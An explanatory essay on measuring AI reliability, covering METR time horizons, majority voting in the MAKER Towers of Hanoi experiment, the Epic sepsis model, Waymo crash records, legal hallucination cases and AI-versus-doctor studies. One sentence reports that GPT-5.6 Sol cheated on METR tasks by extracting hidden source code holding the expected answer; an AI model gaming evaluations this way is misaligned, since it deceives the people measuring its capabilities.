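On the LessWrong forum, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Opus 4.5's longer horizon is more than double GPT-5's, but its shorter one is only two minutes longer.

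Both horizons come from a single curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the chance to be 80%, (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup> must be 1/4. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if *b* is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. The table implies a *b* of about 0.8 for GPT-5 and 0.6 for Opus 4.5. The gap is large because success falls slowly with length, so a developer has to move to much shorter tasks to gain 30 percentage points.

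Success falls slowly because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. A model can easily solve some two-hour tasks but can't solve some ten-minute ones. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% horizon of two hours describes behaviour somewhere between Agent A's and Agent B's. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each mixed task on any run, it would have about a 34% chance of solving a random task of this length five times in a row, compared with 3% if it had a 50% chance on every task.

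*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The two 80% horizons in the table lie near the upper end of this flat stretch, where a small error in estimating a model's success rate could shift its horizon by many minutes.

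For newer models, even the 50% horizon is uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left too few failures to establish an upper limit. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR's results. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models remained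 weaker where success takes judgement, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the newest success rates by task length. It estimates how often the company's agents complete real internal research tasks on their own.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

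Success again falls gradually with task length, and it also depends on the kind of work. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. These are OpenAI's estimates for its own agents, but they fit the commentator Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a research task AI can handle in practice. He writes that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

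Many users would need more than 80% reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be too sensitive to broken tasks. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any task length. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute, but METR has few data points for that part of the curve.

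### How errors compound

According to a common argument, any system that makes occasional mistakes must fail at long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. At 99% per step, this is about 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but agents can notice and repair mistakes. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes in time, only 0.1% of steps would make the task fail, and it would complete 100 steps about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

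Repetition can also correct errors. Suppose a program makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the answer that at least two of them share. A step then goes wrong only if two or three attempts are wrong, so it is right with probability

*p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) = 0.970299 + 0.029403 = 0.999702.

The chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 0.999702<sup>100</sup> ≈ 97%, at three times the cost.

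### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) extended this idea to the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A language model chose every move, and all of them were correct. The system, called MAKER, made a separate call to the model for each move. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one.

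For each move, MAKER collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p* and that all wrong answers are the same. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer three ahead contains three more right votes than wrong ones. Switching right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer three ahead, and the original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>3</sup> times as likely. Because this ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, it is also the odds that the right answer wins.

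If 99.8% of answers are right, the odds that voting picks the right move are 499<sup>3</sup> to 1, or about 124 million to 1, so the chance of any wrong move in the whole task is less than 1%. Without voting, the model would make about 2,100 wrong moves. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds, so the extra rounds added almost nothing to the cost. The recorded answers would also have given a perfect solution under a weaker rule that picks the first answer to get three votes.

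The method worked because the researchers could divide the task into tiny steps with answers that a program can compare exactly. They also gave the model the solution method, so the experiment tested whether it could follow a rule a million times, not whether it could find one. By METR's definition, the length of such a task does not measure its difficulty. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem, so nobody can list the steps in advance or say which answers count as the same.

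Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. A few of the million steps needed notably more votes than the rest, which suggests that the model was more likely to err there. If the right answer to a step came up only 40% of the time and one wrong answer the other 60%, the odds of the right answer winning would be (0.4/0.6)<sup>3</sup>, a probability of only 23%, compared with 40% for a single vote. One such step would probably have made the entire solution wrong. To make repeated mistakes less common, MAKER discarded replies that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong, and asked again.

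Even a few errors that recur on every attempt undo most of the benefit of voting. Suppose that a model always fails on 0.5% of steps and makes independent mistakes 0.5% of the time on the others. Its accuracy per step is still about 99%, but a majority vote of three completes 100 steps only about 60% of the time, compared with 97% if all the errors were independent. More votes would hardly help. Using several different models helps only partly, because language models often share training data and fail in the same ways, as Rabanser and colleagues note. Repetition can help a model almost always solve a task that it usually solves. But GPT-5 failed every run on a third of two-hour tasks, and a vote among those attempts would have failed too.

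## Records of systems in use

Experimenters choose the tasks they give a system and usually know the right answers in advance. When hospitals or taxi passengers use a system, nobody chooses the cases, and an error enters the record only if someone notices it and writes it down. Such records can still show whether a product is as accurate as its seller claims and whether it makes fewer mistakes than people doing the same work.

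### Two products that fell short of their claims

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes medical-records software, supplies hospitals with a program that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of US hospitals had the program by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the program's scores with what happened to the patients in 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

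Epic's documentation listed an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for the program, according to Fierce Healthcare. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so guessing gets 0.5. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. At the alarm threshold their hospital used, the program had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, so it missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and raised about seven false alarms for each true one. Its accuracy was about 80%, while a program that never raised an alarm would have had an accuracy of 93%.

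Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about the ground truth. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis isn't wrong but defines the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A billing code shows that a hospital charged for treating sepsis but is a poor guide to when the illness began, which matters because an alarm is useful only if it comes early.

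Researchers from Michigan and two other universities later examined more than 800,000 patient encounters that took place at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the program's performance varied between hospitals, which is an example of distribution shift. Neither the 0.63 from Michigan nor Epic's own figure therefore applies to hospitals in general. Neither study could show whether the alarms helped patients, because that requires a trial with doctors.

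The US company Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, alleged that the detector was only 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text. Workado had taken the underlying model from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, according to CyberScoop. The model's developers had trained it only on academic writing and ChatGPT output. The academic texts were abstracts of scholarly articles, and Workado had never tested whether the detector reached the advertised accuracy, according to Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025). Even if the model was right about 98% of abstracts, a customer could have inferred little from this about its accuracy on blog posts.

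Accounts of the case differ on what the 53% measures. The FTC's announcement calls it an accuracy rate, but Truth in Advertising describes it as the share of AI-written texts that the detector identified, which is its sensitivity, and says this is barely better than tossing a coin. If it is the sensitivity, the comparison with a coin toss also depends on the share of human texts the detector flags. A detector that flags 53% of AI-written texts and no human ones is right about 76.5% of an even mixture of the two, whereas one that also flags 53% of human texts is right about half. On either reading, the detector's accuracy on an even mixture of general texts was far below 98%.

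The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final order to 28 August 2025. Under the order, Workado may claim a given accuracy only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for the claim, according to a second FTC announcement.

### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well chatbots answer questions about current affairs. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers (Çıtak, 2026).

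The EBU-BBC report found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI-generated answers it examined. The headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* overstates this, because many of the issues concerned sources, and an answer can be true even if it credits the wrong newspaper or none. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20%, which is closer to an error rate in the ordinary sense.

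The average also combines very different results. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, while the other three chatbots averaged about 35%, assuming all four gave the same number of answers. Most of Gemini's issues involved sources. According to ASIS International, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the others.

The journalists who counted the errors had an interest in the result, since chatbots use broadcasters' reporting and compete with them for readers. The full EBU report includes a call for publishers to have more control over how their work is used. But journalists can also notice misquotations that an ordinary user would miss. The audit had no human baseline, so it can't show whether a hurried journalist answering the same questions would have done better.

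Chatbots also change quickly. In a BBC study published in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues, and the figure fell to 37% in the later EBU study. The 45% therefore describes chatbots as they were in 2025. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no repeat of the international audit seems to have appeared by November 2026. In an April 2026 article, Çıtak calls the research new but reports the 2025 results.

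### Invented citations in court

Some lawyers and people representing themselves have filed documents that cite court cases a chatbot made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions that deal with such material. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca* from June 2023, in which a New York court dealt with cases fabricated by ChatGPT.

| Date | Decisions listed | Reported by |
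|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill AI |

The first count comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the second from a short web post, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the third from the software vendor Vaquill AI, which adds that 1,492 of the decisions are from the United States. The list tripled in just over nine months. It grew by about 5.3 decisions a day up to June and 5.0 a day after that, so its growth did not keep accelerating. Courts wrote about 90% of the first 712 decisions in 2025, fewer than two a day, though Charlotin may since have found more from that year.

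These numbers do not measure how often chatbots invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a chatbot's help. If there were 100,000, the listed decisions would correspond to about 2% of them, and if there were 10 million, to about 0.02%. The count can also rise while the technology improves. If ten times as many lawyers use chatbots and each filing is half as likely to contain an invented case, the number of affected filings rises fivefold.

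A false citation also gets onto the list only if an opponent or a judge notices it and the court writes about it. Charlotin acknowledges that the universe of fake citations is "necessarily wider" in a description written when the list had 121 entries and reprinted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Non-existent cases are fairly easy to detect because anyone can look them up, but real cases that do not support the lawyer's argument are harder to catch because someone has to read them. Judges who are more suspicious would find more of both, which could account for part of the increase.

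To get an error rate, researchers have to choose the questions and check every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Varun Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that look up documents before answering. The tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, but the study can't show how many of those errors lawyers would catch before filing.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

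Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The taxis' safety record is better than that of human drivers. Waymo's safety page compares its crash rates with those of people driving in the same places.

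| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A 95% confidence interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the case as unknown until it gets one.

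Waymo cars had about 183 crashes that caused any injury, compared with 1,024 expected for human drivers. At junctions, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, even those in which a person drove into a stationary Waymo.

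The comparison uses different records for driverless cars and human drivers. Companies must report crashes of driverless cars, even minor ones, to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo therefore raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction 74%, so the adjustment cannot explain most of the difference.

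Waymo also excluded freeway driving from both its own data and the human data, and gave more weight to the human crash rate in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It could not adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. The comparison is therefore reasonable for estimating what happens when Waymos replace average drivers, but it does not show that Waymos are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

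An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the main finding. It examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). It counted all crashes serious enough for a police report, a broader category than injury crashes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) adds that Waymos rear-ended another car 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

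But outside researchers still depend on companies to report how far their vehicles have driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that studies of crash rates can cover only the operators that publish their mileage. A company with a poor crash record has less reason to publish it, and Waymo's results are not evidence about its competitors.

A crash count can mislead if it doesn't account for mileage. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But the fleet had grown, and Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that crashes per distance driven had fallen to about a tenth of their earlier level. Of the 186 crashes in the county so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo was stopped, and more than 80%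 caused no apparent injury.

A long record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo says that splitting its miles by version would leave too little data for each. Suppose the cars had driven the last 10 million miles on a new version that doubled the injury crash rate. That would add about seven crashes and raise the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, a change too small to notice in the published figures.

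### How many miles it takes

Fatal crashes are so rare that even 271 million miles are too few to compare their rates. Human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). By the rule of three, with miles in place of test questions, a company's cars must drive about 3 × 100 million = 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that they cause fewer than one per 100 million miles.

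One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million. Even with no fatal crashes, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would rule out only rates above about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is no better than the low end of the human range.

The Los Angeles Times describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and says that the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The San Francisco collision involved at least five vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers the distance its cars have driven too short for a statistically meaningful comparison.

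A smaller improvement takes many more miles to demonstrate. If human drivers have 1.25 fatal crashes per 100 million miles and a driverless fleet has 1.0, the fleet would need to drive about 4.3 billion miles to show the difference at the same level of confidence.

No company can drive such distances before it opens its service. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take almost 14 years to reach 300 million. A fleet of 3,800 would take about four months. Developers therefore often learn of rare failures only after release, when many more cars are on the road.

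Simulation helps with known dangers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But past human crashes do not include mistakes that only a machine would make.

A May 2026 recall covered 3,791 Waymos because their software might slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026). A June notice covers 3,871 cars that might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo was still developing fixes for both faults. The second fault affects driving on freeways, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out.

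### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, in certain circumstances, its self-driving cars stopped or began to stop for such a bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out.

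People outside the company made this problem public. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. In Austin, the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. In a letter published by NHTSA, the district documented 19 violations by Waymos in the first months of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, the car passed while a student was still in the road. A district without cameras might have recorded few or none of these incidents.

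Five of the 19 violations happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to say it had updated the software. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, another Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and sent a question to a remote assistant, one of the people who help the cars interpret unusual situations. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop signs. The mistake therefore involved a person as well as the software. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reports another violation on 25 March, while children were boarding.

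None of the violations in these reports caused a crash, so they do not affect the crash rates in Waymo's table. A car can crash far less often than human drivers and still handle one dangerous situation badly. But it is unclear whether Waymos handle school buses worse than people do. Six vehicles in all passed the bus on 12 January, and nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymos meet or how often human drivers pass one.

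On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo claimed to have finished updating its fleet. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

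If that leaves about 20 school weeks without a violation in Austin, then by the rule of three, the violation rate could still be as high as about 0.15 a week, a tenth of what the district had measured. This would be good evidence of improvement, provided the cars still met buses as often and the cameras still caught every violation. However, Waymo counted citations, and a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited.

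## Comparisons with human judgement

Waymo's crash record is fairly easy to compare with that of human drivers, because crashes can be counted the same way for both. AI diagnoses are harder to compare with doctors' diagnoses, because doctors also decide which answers count as correct, and they often disagree about the same patient.

In 2015, Joann Elmore and colleagues measured this disagreement for breast biopsies. They had 115 American pathologists each diagnose 60 cases from slides, and compared the results with diagnoses that three specialists had agreed on. The pathologists matched the specialists in 75% of cases overall, and in 96% of cases of invasive cancer, but in only 48% of cases of atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it). Before the specialists discussed the cases, all three had given the same diagnosis in only 75% of them. The sample contained an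 unusually large share of difficult cases, so pathologists probably disagree less in everyday work.

Experts also disagree with themselves. When 49 of the pathologists saw the same slides again at least nine months later, they repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of the invasive cancers but only 53% of the cases of atypia.

This affects how to read a machine's score. Suppose two doctors answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. They give the same answer in

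0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of cases. If a tester treats the first doctor's answers as the ground truth, the second doctor scores 82%, and a program that is always right scores only 90%.

### What counts as human level

Whether a system reaches human level depends first on which people it is compared with. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) scored people and language models on a detective game. The average human player scored 1.43 and the best scored 1.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, above the average player but below the best. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-pro scored 2.14, higher than any human player.

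Whether AI or human experts perform better can depend on how much time they are given. In a 2024 study by METR, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts on machine-learning research tasks when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now out of date, but a comparison at a single time limit can still mislead.

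The tools doctors can use also affect how they compare with AI. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO combines several AI agents, which start with limited information about a patient and request more. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of complex cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference works. In a 2025 preprint on the same system, doctors who were not allowed to look anything up averaged about 20%. Being able to look things up probably explains part of the difference between the two groups of doctors, though they may have differed in other ways. Both comparisons were simulated, and neither included a team of specialists, who would normally handle such cases.

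### Statistical rules and experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with statistical rules long before language models existed. The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. A statistical rule, in his sense, combines a few recorded facts in a fixed way. For example, a rule for predicting whether a prisoner will break parole might add points for each earlier conviction and subtract points for age.

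*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, an article on forensic science, describes Meehl's review of twenty studies on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations. It says that the rules consistently outperformed skilled people. Meehl himself concluded more cautiously that the rule was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate in all but one study. Many clinical psychologists reacted with what Daniel Kahneman later called "hostility and disbelief".

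In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies that compared rules with experts in predicting human health and behaviour. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the method of analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. Neither was clearly better in the rest.

Unlike the pathologists, a rule always gives the same answer to the same facts. A rule is also the better choice if it performs only as well as people but costs less. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* suggests that practitioners still see little need for rules because they do not feel that their own decisions are poor. Their work may give them few chances to find out. An employer, for instance, rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done.

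*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* reports a newer comparison, in which therapists and a machine learning model did about equally well at predicting which of the therapists' patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were correct for 63% of patients and the model for 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not make it more accurate. The study also found no sign that therapists were right more often when they felt more confident.

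Meehl recognised an important exception. A rule might give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, based on his age, his subject and how introverted he is. If his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg, nobody should rely on the rule. Any person would see at once that the injury makes the trip unlikely, but the rule gets it wrong because broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind it.

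Letting experts override a rule helps only if they can recognise real exceptions to it. Suppose a rule makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right, and an expert reverses 20 of them. If the expert has picked cases where the rule is unusually weak, and 12 of the 20 were wrong, the total rises to 80 + 12 − 8 = 84. But if the rule is as accurate on those 20 as on the rest, only four were wrong, and the total falls to 80 + 4 − 16 = 68. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a rule seem to find too many exceptions.

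A language model is less limited than Meehl's rules because it can take account of a fact that nobody anticipated, such as a broken leg, if someone has written it down. It still lacks the information a doctor gets by watching the patient limp into the room.

### Language models and doctors

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) tested OpenAI's language model o1 on written cases and on 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency room of a Boston hospital. *Science* published the final version in April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman". For each emergency patient, o1 and two experienced doctors received the text of the hospital's records as it stood on arrival, after the first examination and on admission. Other doctors then judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model.

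According to the medical information service epocrates, o1's diagnosis on arrival was correct or nearly correct for 67.1% of the patients, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two doctors. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that, with more detailed information, the model was right about 82% of the time and the doctors about 70% to 79%.

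When patients arrived, the model was right about 51 of them and the better of the two doctors about 42, a difference of nine. Suppose that in 25 cases only one of them was right, the model in 17 and the doctor in 8. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. Two doctors are also a small sample of the profession.

The patients were real, but o1 worked only from notes in which a nurse or doctor had already decided what to record, and it did not examine or treat anyone. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. o1's advantage was larger on written cases about treatment, where it scored 89% and the doctors 34%. However, a good plan for a written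 case may not work for a patient who cannot afford the drug or misses appointments.

TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a study in which Google and a Boston hospital let a chatbot, AMIE, talk to patients before their booked appointments. The study analysed 98 patients seen between April and November 2025. A doctor watched every conversation and could stop it, but never had to. The supervisors recorded one hallucination and added an explanation for the patient in five cases. By the rule of three, no stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and psychiatric complaints.

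Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) adds that the doctors' final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list for 56% of patients, among the first three for 75% and among the first seven for 90%. These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy, because many of the doctors had read its report, which may have influenced their diagnosis. Reviewers who compared treatment plans without knowing who had written them found the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. AMIE had no access to a full medical record or a physical examination, so it did not have the same information as the doctors.

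A study without a comparison group cannot show whether patients did better because of the chatbot. Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says Google has since begun a nationwide trial comparing AI-supported appointments with ordinary ones.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by OpenAI and a chain of clinics in Nairobi, compared clinicians with and without a language model that checked their notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. But in follow-up calls, patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they were doing. Many people who visit a clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so it takes a very large study to detect the benefit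 of a moderate reduction in errors. Many of the errors may also have been too small to affect anyone's health.

### The model alone and people who use it

A model's score when tested alone does little to predict how well people will do with its help. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the British public, first released in 2025. Participants read doctors' descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the chatbots.

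| | Chatbots alone | People using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The conversations suggest this was because users often left out details that were in the full description, and the chatbots often named several possible conditions, only some of them relevant. The chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answer.

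When language models played the patients, the results were better than with real people. A company that tests its medical chatbot only on simulated users could therefore overestimate how much it helps. The study is limited because its participants were not ill, and a person in pain might describe symptoms differently from someone reading about them. It also used chatbots from 2024, and a newer one might ask for the missing details. Checking this would require another test with people, since the old models already scored nearly 95% on naming conditions by themselves.

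Doctors have had mixed success with chatbots. Cohen's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes two trials led by Stanford researchers. In the first, from October 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a chatbot had a median score of 76%, only slightly higher than the 74% for those without one, even though the chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

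In the second trial, doctors decided what to do next for five patients based on real cases. One question was whether to biopsy a suspicious lung mass at once or wait for more images. The 46 doctors with a chatbot did about as well as the chatbot alone, and scored 6.5 points higher than the 46 who had only internet searches and reference works. The doctors with a chatbot also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain part of the improvement.

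### When a team beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But they did significantly worse, by about 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Combining people with AI usually produced better results than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person to a more accurate AI usually made the result worse. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on decisions, such as whether an image is fake, and to do better on creative tasks, such as writing a text. MIT Sloan lists creative work with generative AI among the promising uses. However, only about a tenth of the results concerned creative tasks, and the experiments were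 published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them used a chatbot like today's.

A less accurate person can easily do harm. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a person is right on 70%, and their errors are independent.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 630 | 270 |
| AI wrong | 70 | 30 |

The person and the AI disagree on 340 cases, of which the AI gets 270 right and the person 70. If the person always accepts the AI's answer, the team gets 900 right, the same as the AI alone. If the person settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, the team gets about 800 right, made up of the 630 cases where both are right and half of the disagreements. To beat the AI, the person must pick the right side in more than 270 of the 340 disagreements, or 79%. Picking the right side every time would bring the total to 970, so the possible gain is large. But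 this requires people to recognise their own mistakes, and the therapists' confidence did not indicate when they were wrong.

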